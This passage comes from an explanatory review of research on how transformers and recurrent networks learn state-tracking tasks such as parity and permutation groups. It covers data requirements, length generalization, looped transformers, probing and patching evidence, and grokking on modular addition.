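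Training was also erratic. Runs with identical settings diverged from one another, and some lost accuracy partway through. Randomly switching off units during training helped on some tasks and hurt on others, while averaging the weights over recent steps helped more generally. Training on longer strings also gave good results on most tasks, but it was too unstable and compute-intensive to pursue. Training was more reliable on A5, where the median run was above 99% accuracy at every depth from eight layers up.

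*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) reports a similar problem on A5. As its transformers grew from one layer to eight, the sequence length they could handle rose roughly as theory predicts, but some deeper models did worse than shallower ones, for reasons that are still unknown. These problems limit what the successes imply about large language models, because a developer can't train a frontier model 20 times and keep the one that happened to learn state tracking.

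### When labels are missing

Text rarely states the full situation after each event, so Liu and colleagues also tried two kinds of supervision weaker than a label at every position.

In one test, the labels showed only part of the state. For S5 they showed one entry of the current reordering, and for the nine-square gridworld they showed only whether the piece was at an end of the row. On strings of length 40, the best of 25 transformer runs scored 99.6% on S5 and 100% on the gridworld. An LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network) scored 100% on every task.

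The other test used strings of length 100 and kept the labels complete, but hid them at random positions. As labels became rarer, transformers stayed accurate on parity but lost a lot of accuracy on S5. The LSTM stayed at 100% on both, even though it had only one layer and a hidden state of 128 numbers.

Hiding labels doesn't change which solutions a network can represent, so the worse result on S5 must come from how the network learns. A plausible explanation is that each label helps a transformer less than it helps a recurrent network. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so a label at any position helps correct that update, whereas a transformer's layers have separate weights. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

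### All at once, in order or in pairs

Analyzing training mathematically is much harder than building a solution by hand, and so far it has been done only for simple networks. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the task in which a network receives k moves from a group and must output only their combined effect. It compares three kinds of network, none of them a transformer.

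The shallowest has one layer of hidden units between input and output, so it has to combine all k moves at once. This is expensive. Combining moves amounts to multiplication (a counter's moves, for instance, act like rotations of a circle), but each hidden unit can only add up its inputs and apply a fixed function, such as squaring. For two inputs, two units are enough to make a product:

z₁z₂ = ¼[(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]

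For k inputs, the same trick needs a unit for each pattern of plus and minus signs. Flipping every sign in a pattern gives an equivalent unit, so 2^(k−1) units are enough, and no sum of k-th powers with fewer terms works. For a counter with n states, the full network needs about (k+1) · 2^(k−1) · n/2 hidden units. With ten states, that is 30 units for two moves and 1,120 for six.

Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 such networks on counters, varying the number of states, the number of moves and the network width. The width needed for near-perfect learning grew in line with the formula. Networks somewhat narrower than that often learned partial solutions that did fairly well.

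The theory also predicts the order in which these networks learn. They learn a group's components one at a time, and the simpler ones tend to come first. On the three-cup group, the network first learned whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and later learned the part that involves the shifts. The delay between the two grew with sequence length.

A recurrent network can avoid the exponential cost by combining the moves in order, and a deeper feed-forward network can avoid it by combining neighbouring pairs, as in a scan:

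| Network | Strategy | Hidden units | Steps in sequence | Evidence that training finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | All k moves at once | Grows as 2^k | 1 | Theory for an idealized case, and 2,205 runs |
| Recurrent | One move after another | About \|G\|^1.5, for any k | About k | Partial, from trained networks |
| Deep feed-forward | Neighbouring pairs | About \|G\|^1.5 for each pair | log₂ k | None, a construction only |

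Marchetti and colleagues say they have not proved that gradient descent finds either of the efficient solutions. Their evidence in the recurrent case is that the weights of some trained networks came to resemble the constructed ones. Their analysis of the shallow network relies on starting weights close to zero and on training with every possible sequence.

The exponential requirement doesn't directly apply to shallow transformers, because attention can count over a whole sequence, as it does in the two-layer solution for the cups. Marchetti and colleagues leave open when training leads a transformer to use such algebraic shortcuts and when it leads one to combine moves in order or in pairs.

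### How much data the solutions take

Liu and colleagues gave their networks new strings throughout training, so their results don't show how few strings the networks needed. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues measured this minimum with more than 200,000 training runs in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026). The main task was adding a sequence of numbers modulo m, which is equivalent to running a counter with m states. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set, up to 16 million examples, with which at least one of 15 runs solved the task almost perfectly on new examples.

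With a label at every position and a mixture of lengths, a six-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM needed these numbers of examples:

| States | Network | Lengths up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| 2 | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Transformer | 671 | 14,500 | 2 million | Not learned |
| 5 | LSTM | 153 | 107 | 80 | 47 |
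| 20 | Transformer | 4,500 | 190,900 | Not learned | Not learned |
| 20 | LSTM | 1,300 | 934 | 870 | 820 |

The LSTM needed fewer training sequences when they were longer. Each labelled position is another example of the same update, so the LSTM learns more from a long sequence than from a short one. Longer sequences and more states both made the task harder for the transformer.

When trained only on final answers, the transformer learned parity for lengths up to 10 but not up to 20, while the LSTM needed 54 examples for lengths up to 30. The ranking reversed when the networks had to write out the running totals after reading the whole input. With five states and lengths up to 20, the number of examples the transformer needed fell from 2 million to 1,700, because it could read its own earlier totals. The number the LSTM needed rose from 80 to 68,100, probably because it had to hold the entire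 input in its hidden state before it could start writing.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether learning one length helps a network learn the others. They trained a separate network for each length from 2 to 10, added up the examples these needed, and divided by the number a single network needed to learn all nine lengths. A ratio well above 1 means the network uses a shared method across lengths. With five states and only final answers as labels, the ratio was 21 for the LSTM and 0.8 for the transformer. On S5, the ratios were 298 and 1.3, respectively. They conclude that the transformer learns each length more or less from scratch, whereas a recurrent network has to carry everything it needs in its current state and so tends to learn a reusable step. They call this tendency an "induction bias", after the repeated step in a proof by induction.

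This fits the idea of parallel shortcuts well, but the number of training examples is indirect evidence about what happens inside a network. Mixing sequence lengths also accounted for part of the number needed. The transformer needed only 20,800 examples with five states when every sequence had length 30. Liu and colleagues also used a single length, and a looser standard of success, which helps explain how their networks learned a five-state counter over 100 symbols.

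Limited data may also explain why a transformer in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) fitted its training sequences on the three-cups group but not new ones. The paper links this failure to the finding by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had solved the same group with an unlimited supply of strings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that learning to control a robot or a computer interface from final outcomes alone could be even harder, and that the need for data at long lengths may be one reason language models get worse with very long inputs. Both suggestions are still guesses. The transformers in the study had at most six layers and started from random weights, and a two-layer version showed similar trends. A large language model has many more layers and has already learned from a huge variety of text, which could make a new state-tracking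 task either easier or harder to learn.

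## How the learned solutions fail on unfamiliar inputs

The transformers in the last section were nearly perfect on new strings of the kind they had trained on, but did much worse on other strings. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on parity, using strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length in which the share of 1s ranged from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half, while an LSTM's stayed at 100%.

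### A count that training covers only in part

The change makes unfamiliar counts common, which matters for a network that counts the 1s and looks up the remainder. A random training string of 40 symbols has 20 ones on average, and about one in 450 has at most 10 or at least 30. When 5% of the symbols are 1s, a string typically has two, a count found in fewer than one in a billion training strings.

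To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues grouped the test strings by their number of 1s. Accuracy was indeed lower for counts further from 20. Low counts caused more errors than high ones, even though training strings pass through the low counts on the way to 20 and are labelled at every position. This is probably because low counts appeared only near the start of training strings, whereas a test string could still have a count of two at position 40. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training weakened this link between count and position, and accuracy at low counts improved a great deal.

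The errors come from a count that the network introduces to work in parallel. The count isn't part of the task, and training covers only some of its values.

### Longer strings

Liu and colleagues also trained networks on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 128. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length on both parity and nested brackets, while the LSTM again made no errors.

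Position codes, the vectors that mark where each symbol stands, cause part of the problem. A network trained on 40 symbols has never processed the code for position 41. Liu and colleagues therefore added a random number between 0 and 400 to all the positions in each training batch, so that training covered every position in the test. This helped considerably but didn't make the networks perfect, and neither did leaving out the position codes. On the nine-square gridworld, the usual sine-wave codes and codes that simply grow with position did about equally well at length 40, but the sine-wave codes did much worse at length 80.

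Better position codes can't fix everything, because longer strings also produce larger counts. A random string of 128 symbols has about 64 ones, more than any string of 40 symbols can have. When an associative scan tracks five objects, its intermediate results are always among the same 120 reorderings, so training can cover all of them. But each doubling of the length would need another round of pairing, and training on short strings doesn't require the network to learn that round.

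### Which algorithms extend to any length

On some tasks, transformers do generalize to sequences much longer than those they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another, so given "2 5", the network should output 2, 3, 4, 5. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. A simple procedure that doesn't depend on length is enough for this task: find the latest start marker, read the two endpoints, and add one to the last number written unless it is already the endpoint.

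Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, to predict which tasks behave this way. Its programs can transform each position separately and gather information from earlier positions, as attention does, but they can't branch or loop. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can express the solution, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

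The counting solution for parity fails the first condition in a network with only standard components, because longer strings need a wider feed-forward block. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), there is no known RASP-L program for parity, addition or copying a sequence, and transformers have trouble generalizing to longer inputs on all three. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, networks could handle inputs ten symbols longer than any in training on tasks with short programs, but not on the other tasks. When they rewrote parity and addition problems in formats that did have short programs, networks could handle longer inputs on those too.

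The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This is a simplicity prior, with length counted in transformer operations rather than ordinary program steps. Zhou and colleagues offer it as a tool for prediction and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

Failing to find a RASP-L program for a task doesn't prove that none exists. A related language, C-RASP (short for Counting RASP), is easier to reason about, so researchers can prove that a task lies outside it. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. They can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, for example, but not whether the number of 1s is even. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized learner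 trained on longer and longer inputs eventually arrives at a solution that works at every length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalization so far.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that no general method can calculate the length at which training can stop under this guarantee. Two programs may agree on every string up to some length and differ only on longer ones. If a computer could calculate a safe training length from the size of the programs, it could decide whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent by testing them on all strings up to that length. No algorithm can decide this in general, so the safe length must grow faster than any computable function of program size.

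The safe length grows only exponentially with program size for a narrower class of programs, which corresponds to transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of digits. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also derives bounds for transformers of this kind with several layers, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reduces the exponential to a polynomial by measuring each string's length after abbreviating its repeated stretches. These are all worst-case results, and in practice transformers often begin to generalize to longer inputs at much shorter training lengths.

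Theory also suggests why parity is hard to learn. Flipping any one symbol of a string changes its parity, so no function is more sensitive to its input. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that the weight settings that compute such functions are isolated points in the space of possible weights. Training is therefore more likely to settle on functions that are sensitive to only a few symbols. This is consistent with the erratic results Liu and colleagues got when they trained transformers on parity.

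### Two ways to sort a list

Even when a task has a solution that extends to longer inputs, training may find a different one. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers from smallest to largest. All the networks they studied did this perfectly, but when the second attention layer was removed, some still sorted perfectly and others failed completely. Only the networks that relied on both attention layers could also sort much longer lists almost perfectly.

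To sort a list, a network has to repeatedly find the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. The one-layer method spreads its attention over several candidates (3.6 on average), and later parts of the network seem to pick one of them. This works when the numbers are well spread out but fails on runs of consecutive numbers, even in short lists. For numbers drawn from 1 to 128, the average gap is about 7.6 in a list of 16, about 2 in a list of 64, and exactly 1 in a list of all 128. Small gaps are too rare in training to affect accuracy much, but they are normal in longer lists.

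In the two-layer method, the first attention layer usually handles the small gaps and the second handles the larger ones. For gaps in between, the first layer also seems to give the second a rough upper limit, which narrows the candidates. For gaps of average size, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

Which of the two methods a run learned depended on the random starting weights. When the starting weights in both layers had a scale of 0.01, 26% of 100 runs learned the two-layer method. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero.

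Using both layers was not always better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained similar networks to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions extended better to longer lists. The two-layer solutions had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The one-layer solutions had more trouble with duplicates. So a network's accuracy on long lists depends on whether the inputs it gets wrong become more common as lists grow. Both sorting methods also work in parallel, finding the next number in a single forward pass without going through the list item by item.

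### When a network can fill in missing cases

Transformers can sometimes work out missing cases from the ones they have seen, and when they can, rare counts and small gaps matter less. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a row of cells containing 0s and 1s, where each cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. Gray left one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the training error wherever it occurred, so the transformers never received the correct output for it. Changing any one cell of the hidden pattern reverses the answer, so methods that guess from the most similar examples always get it wrong.

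After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had learned the hidden case. Gray then trained for 220 passes on patterns where runs had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The training data contained indirect evidence about the missing output. The networks had to predict four steps in a row, each from their own previous predictions, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern led to errors in cells that did count. Gray showed that two steps are enough to determine the missing output and that one step contains no information about it. On a larger rule with eight of its 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded with four-step training and none did with one-step training.

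This disproves the strong claim that transformers can only guess from similar examples, but it is compatible with their failure on longer inputs, which Gray doesn't dispute. A parity network trained on strings of 40 symbols has no comparable evidence to learn from, because none of its training errors depend on whether 64 is odd or even.

A shortcut learned early can also hinder later learning. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared BERT, a transformer language model with separate weights in each layer, with ALBERT, a version that uses the same weights in every layer. The networks had to work out chains of four variables, each defined in terms of the one before, with the definitions shuffled. They trained on three tasks in turn, each based on a different reflection of a triangle and so equivalent to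 parity. After the first task, both networks solved chains of four. On chains of six, BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth variables, while ALBERT did well. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster.

In a harder version, the networks had to combine operations from different tasks, and both did poorly after learning the tasks separately. Mixing the tasks in stages brought a small ALBERT close to the accuracy it reached when trained on everything at once, but left a small BERT below its own best level. Redman and colleagues attribute BERT's result to an entrenched shortcut, citing its attention patterns. In later layers, BERT mostly attended to one symbol in the first definition, whereas ALBERT mostly attended to the preceding definition, as a step-by-step method would. The researchers didn't test whether these patterns cause the difference, so the explanation remains tentative.

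### Writing down each state

If the count causes the failures, one remedy is to make it unnecessary. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which the correct state followed each symbol. At test time, the transformers used a scratchpad, writing each state themselves and reading it when computing the next one. Each new state then depends only on the previous state and the current symbol.

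The scratchpad alone did not help with longer strings, because the network could still learn the same parallel solution and ignore the written states. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby symbols. With both changes, the transformer was as reliable as the LSTM on unfamiliar mixes of symbols and on longer strings, but it lost the speed advantage of the parallel solution because it had to produce the states one at a time.

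More recent work with a pretrained language model also suggests that writing out the steps isn't enough for a model to handle longer sequences. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on sequences of up to 32 swaps among five objects, with the full arrangement written out after every move. The model got every final arrangement right at 32 moves, but only 35.6% at 64, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8%, or chance level, at 256. It still had to find the latest state and the right move in an increasingly long text, which may explain the errors.

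### Feeding the state back

A network can also carry its state forward without writing it down. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides eight layers into two groups. The first group processes all known symbols in parallel, as usual. The second processes them in order, and at each symbol it also receives its own final output from the previous symbol. The chain of computation therefore grows with the input, while the number of layers per symbol stays the same.

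Zhang and colleagues trained this network on parity with at most 40 bits. Two of the five ways of dividing the layers then gave 100% accuracy at 256 bits in all three runs, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer stayed at chance. On S5, where the moves were swaps and training used 32 moves, the best division reached 97% accuracy at 256 moves, and the ordinary transformer was below 1%. Without the feedback, the new network did no better than chance on strings of 64 symbols.

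Wang and colleagues used a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before answering. They took the middle eight of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers and ran them once for each move, training the model so that the k-th run gave the arrangement after k moves. They also kept the internal vectors at a constant scale from one run to the next. These are the results on the swap task, as the percentage of final arrangements that were entirely correct, for models trained on at most 32 moves:

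| Model | 64 moves | 256 moves | 512 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, eight layers | About 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, writing out each state | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | 100 | 97.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, looped | Not reported | 99.5 | 95.5 |

The models differ in size and earlier training, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of architectures, and the experiments within each study are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues fed the state back only after every fourth symbol, accuracy stayed at 99% on 64-bit parity but fell from 100% to 20% on the swap task with 64 moves. On a simpler version of the five-object task, Wang and colleagues' model generalized to 16 times the training length. It reached less than twice the training length without the constant scale, and at most eight times when trained only on final answers.

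They also started one model from a network that had already learned to track short sequences in a single pass. On A5, this model generalized to only about 1.4 times the training length, while models that started from the original Qwen weights generalized to at least 16 times. It kept its one-pass solution and never learned the repeated step. This is more direct evidence than the BERT comparison that learning a parallel solution can prevent a model from learning a sequential one.

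### Where recurrence stops working

The Recurrent Looped Transformer's accuracy was close to chance on the standard version of S5, where any of the 120 reorderings can be a move. On addition, after training on numbers of up to eight digits, every eight-layer model got only 15% to 17% of the digits right at 32 digits. Recurrence makes a general step-by-step solution possible, but a short training run may not find it.

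Looping also works best when the task has an inherent order. When the model of Wang and colleagues had to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, no training method they tried generalized beyond 3.5 times the training length. They point out that the natural method explores many paths at once, so no single intermediate state corresponds to each loop. The number of loops also matters. At 512 moves, a few extra loops reduced accuracy almost to zero, so they trained the model to signal when it had finished.

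Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined why looped transformers eventually fail. They trained small models to follow chains of relations from one entity to another, with inputs of up to 12 symbols. In one type of model, only 5.5% of the steps from the 12th to the 19th were correct when the input had 30 symbols. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state with the state from a run on the first 20 symbols of the same input, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%, so the model still had a usable rule, but its internal state had degraded.

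The models rarely recovered from a mistake, so small errors add up. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 256 steps is entirely correct only about 8% of the time. Liang and colleagues also found models that gave correct answers on longer inputs without clearly representing every intermediate state. One task was to repeatedly multiply a number, add one and take the remainder after division by 50. If one of the multipliers is 10, any two values that differ by 5 before that step lead to the same result, so the model can answer correctly without telling them apart.

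A learned solution fails when an input depends on something that training did not determine, such as the remainder for an unseen count, the order of two very close numbers, or the next update from a state that has drifted. Parallel solutions are often more exposed to this because their intermediate quantities or rounds of combination grow with the input. A sequential solution can reuse one update that was tested many times in training, as long as the state stays close to those seen in training. Parallelism alone doesn't cause brittleness, since the two-layer sorting method is parallel and extends to longer lists, and sequential models that write out their steps or run in loops can still break down.

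## What small trained networks do inside

Errors on unusual inputs give clues about a network's method, but several methods can produce the same errors. Researchers therefore also study activations, the vectors a network computes at each layer and position. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this for networks that track reorderings of three or five objects. They listed the algorithms a transformer could use for the task, worked out what each would look like in the activations, and checked which ones the trained networks resembled.

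### Reading activations and replacing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations, without changing the network. Li and colleagues trained two linear probes for each layer, one to predict the current arrangement of the objects and the other to predict only its parity, meaning whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to reach. If a probe succeeds on new sequences after layer 4 but not after layer 3, the fourth layer has made that information easy to read, though the network may not use it.

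Activation patching tests that. Take the cups word abbabaab, which ends in the arrangement 123. Changing its first move to b gives bbbabaab, which ends in 132. The experimenter runs the network on the changed word but overwrites some of its activations with those from the original word. If the answer switches from 132 to 123, the overwritten activations carried information about the first move that the rest of the network relied on. Li and colleagues measured the size of the switch as

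effect = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

where D is the log-probability of the original word's answer minus that of the changed word's answer. An effect of 0 means that patching did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

The main experiments overwrote a whole prefix at one layer, from the first position up to some position t. Varying t and the layer shows how far information about the first move has travelled along the sequence.

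### Four candidate algorithms

This information moves one position per layer in a sequential algorithm, while its reach doubles with each layer in an associative scan. For a scan over eight moves, the patched prefix has to extend to position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three to restore the original answer. A fully parallel algorithm, such as the two-layer counting solution for the cups, finishes after a fixed number of layers regardless of input length.

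The fourth candidate, which Li and colleagues had not seen anyone propose, combines two of these methods. It first computes the parity of every arrangement in parallel by counting the moves that are themselves odd. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and a scan then finds the rest of the answer.

| Algorithm | What probes can read after layer l | Prefix that patching must restore |
|---|---|---|
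| Sequential | Arrangements after about the first l moves | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Every arrangement, from some fixed layer on | Short up to a fixed layer, then the whole input |
| Associative | Arrangements after up to about 2^l moves | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Every parity from an early layer on, but full arrangements only after up to about 2^l moves | Doubles if both words end with the same parity, otherwise the whole input from an early layer on |

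The last row has two cases because the final position already holds a parity after the first few layers. If the two words end with different parities, restoring earlier positions after those layers can repair everything except the parity. The network should then give an answer that has the wrong parity but is otherwise partly right.

### Two solutions from the same training

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves for each of S3 and S5, and set aside a tenth for analysis. In most experiments, the researchers started with Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 layers and 160 million weights, already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further to give the arrangement after every move. They also trained larger and smaller Pythia models and several sizes of GPT-2, some from random weights.

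On both S3 and S5, the networks fell into two groups. Patching and probing both matched the associative scan in one group and the parity-associative algorithm in the other. After about the second layer of a parity-associative network trained on S3, the probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the network had computed only the parity, since three of the six arrangements have each parity. Patching the middle layers of these networks produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

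In the parity-first networks, some early-layer heads attended mainly to odd moves. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it put significantly more attention on odd moves than on even ones. The top heads in the parity-first networks scored 90% on S3 and 84% on S5, while no head in the scan networks scored above 6%. Attention in the scan networks formed a rough tree, with later layers drawing on positions further apart.

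Forcing a network's attention elsewhere tests whether the network depends on what it attends to, which attention patterns alone don't prove. Gatmiry and colleagues did this with their sorting networks. When they made the second layer attend to a number of their choice, the networks that relied on both layers nearly always wrote that number next. Forcing the first layer's attention, without changing what that layer passed to the second, had less and less effect as the gap between neighbouring numbers grew.

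Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm, which is unsurprising because 12 layers are too few to process 100 moves one at a time. They also found no sign of the fully parallel algorithm, which is more informative. The parity-first networks found the first of the two counters that solve S3 in constant depth, but they seem to have worked out the rest by combining neighbouring stretches of moves. This may help explain why the shallow networks that Liu and colleagues trained did so poorly on the cups.

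When Li and colleagues plotted the activations for the six arrangements in S3, the points formed a triangular prism. Height gave the parity, and the vertical edge gave the rest of the answer. Each edge joined one odd and one even arrangement, and these pairings varied from run to run. The activations for S5 were less tidy, forming four clusters according to the position of one of the objects, with two of its five positions sharing a cluster.

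Both types of network were almost perfect up to a length close to that of the training sequences and then lost accuracy abruptly. The scan networks usually stayed accurate on longer sequences, and their parity predictions failed at the same length as their full answers. In the parity-first networks, the full answers failed at shorter lengths than the parity predictions. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks compute the rest of the answer partly by heuristics or memorization. A parity-first network therefore uses a correct count to narrow down the answer and a less reliable method to choose among the remaining possibilities.

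They warn that matching a predicted pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. For example, they suspect that some networks run several overlapping scans, because the attention trees contained redundant and crossing links. The experiments give stronger evidence against the algorithms whose patterns never appeared. The experiments don't show whether language models use either method to follow events described in ordinary text.

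### What decides between the two

Sometimes the order of the training data alone decided which solution a network learned. Across all the runs, architecture and starting weights mattered most, and size mattered little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two solutions, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the scan, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the parity-first solution. The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode positions and whether each layer's attention and feedforward parts run in sequence or in parallel. The experiments don't show which difference is responsible.

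The two types separate early in training. Scan networks improve on parity and full arrangements together, and usually reach a low error sooner. Parity-first networks learn the parity for all 100 positions before they make much progress on the arrangements. For this comparison, Li and colleagues could therefore classify most networks after 10,000 training steps by how accuracy changed with length, without waiting for the full probing and patching patterns.

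A preliminary task could also influence which solution a network learned. Networks first trained to predict parity alone went on to learn the parity-first solution, even when they were pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the scan. To steer networks towards the scan instead, Li and colleagues made up documents whose only "words" were the six S3 moves. Each document mixed a few topics, and each topic favoured some moves over others. Networks first trained to predict the next word of these documents always learned the scan afterwards. Documents of uniformly random moves had no such effect, so extra training alone was not the cause. Why topics favour the scan remains unclear.

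Training on short sequences first and then longer ones did not reliably favour either solution. Of five GPT-2 runs, two learned the scan and three learned the parity-first method. However, after training on sequences of 25 moves, only the networks that later learned the scan could handle 50.

### Addition as rotation

Pythia-160M is too large for anyone to describe this computation weight by weight. Researchers have come much closer to a complete description for a smaller task, adding two numbers modulo p. This is the two-move case of the task that Marchetti and colleagues studied. Two inputs leave no long chain of steps to shorten, but researchers can see in detail what kind of method training can find.

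Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which gives (0.50, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

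cos(300° + 90°) = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30°, or 1 o'clock, which matches the remainder of 1 when 10 + 3 is divided by 12. The method doesn't need to check whether the sum has passed 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is a narrow margin. The network widens it by using several circles, on which consecutive numbers are different angles apart, and adding up the scores. With a second circle on which each step is 150°, the scores for 10 + 3 are:

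| Candidate | 1 | 0 or 2 | 11 or 3 | 10 or 4 | 9 or 5 | 8 or 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Steps of 150° | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The margin has grown from 0.13 to 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 circles possible modulo 113. In general, if consecutive numbers on circle k are an angle w_k apart, the score of candidate c is a weighted sum of the terms cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

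Nanda and colleagues supported this description with measurements and interventions. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and about 85% of the units in the feed-forward block responded mainly to a single circle. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores greatly increased the error, while keeping only these five reduced it by 70%. When they removed only the ten directions in the feed-forward block's output that encode the cosines and sines of the sums, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

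This is a compact algorithm that is correct on nearly every pair, including pairs left out of training. The task is also easier than those of the state-tracking networks, because the input is always two numbers below 113 and the network never has to handle a longer input or a larger count.

### From memorized pairs to a rule

Before learning this algorithm, the network quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs but did badly on all the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

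Nanda and colleagues looked in earlier versions of the network for the five circles that the finished network used. At each stage, they measured the error with only those circles in the output, and the error on the training pairs with only those circles removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy looked stable, but removing the circles raised the error more and more because the rotation algorithm was forming alongside the memorized answers. Over the next few thousand passes, the network lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped only then.

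Weight decay, a standard training method that continually shrinks all the weights, seems to drive the change. The rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a later theory in which the two solutions compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted that a network that has learned a rule can go back to memorizing if training continues on too little data. Both solutions run in the same single layer, so the switch isn't evidence about whether training favours solutions with fewer steps.

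Design choices can change how long the delay before generalization lasts without changing the kind of structure the network learns. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) varied where a one-layer transformer applies layer normalization, an operation that rescales vectors to a standard size. Networks that normalized the input to the feed-forward block generalized soonest, but every arrangement that generalized learned the same kind of periodic structure. Networks that normalized only the inputs that determine the attention weights had not generalized after 10,000 passes. Singh and colleagues think that a network without normalization memorizes partly through the size of its vectors. In support of this, they found that removing the size information greatly increased the error on training pairs while the network was memorizing,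 and increased it less once the network began to generalize.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Adding angles this way requires multiplying the cosines and sines of the two inputs, which attention can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a transformer with all its attention weights fixed at the same value still learned addition modulo 59. They called the angle-adding method the "clock" and the method this network appeared to use the "pizza".

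The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15°. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which have the same sum modulo 12, is at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. Doubling the angle gives the same direction for both ends of the line, since 2 × 15° = 30° and 2 × 195° = 390° = 360° + 30°.

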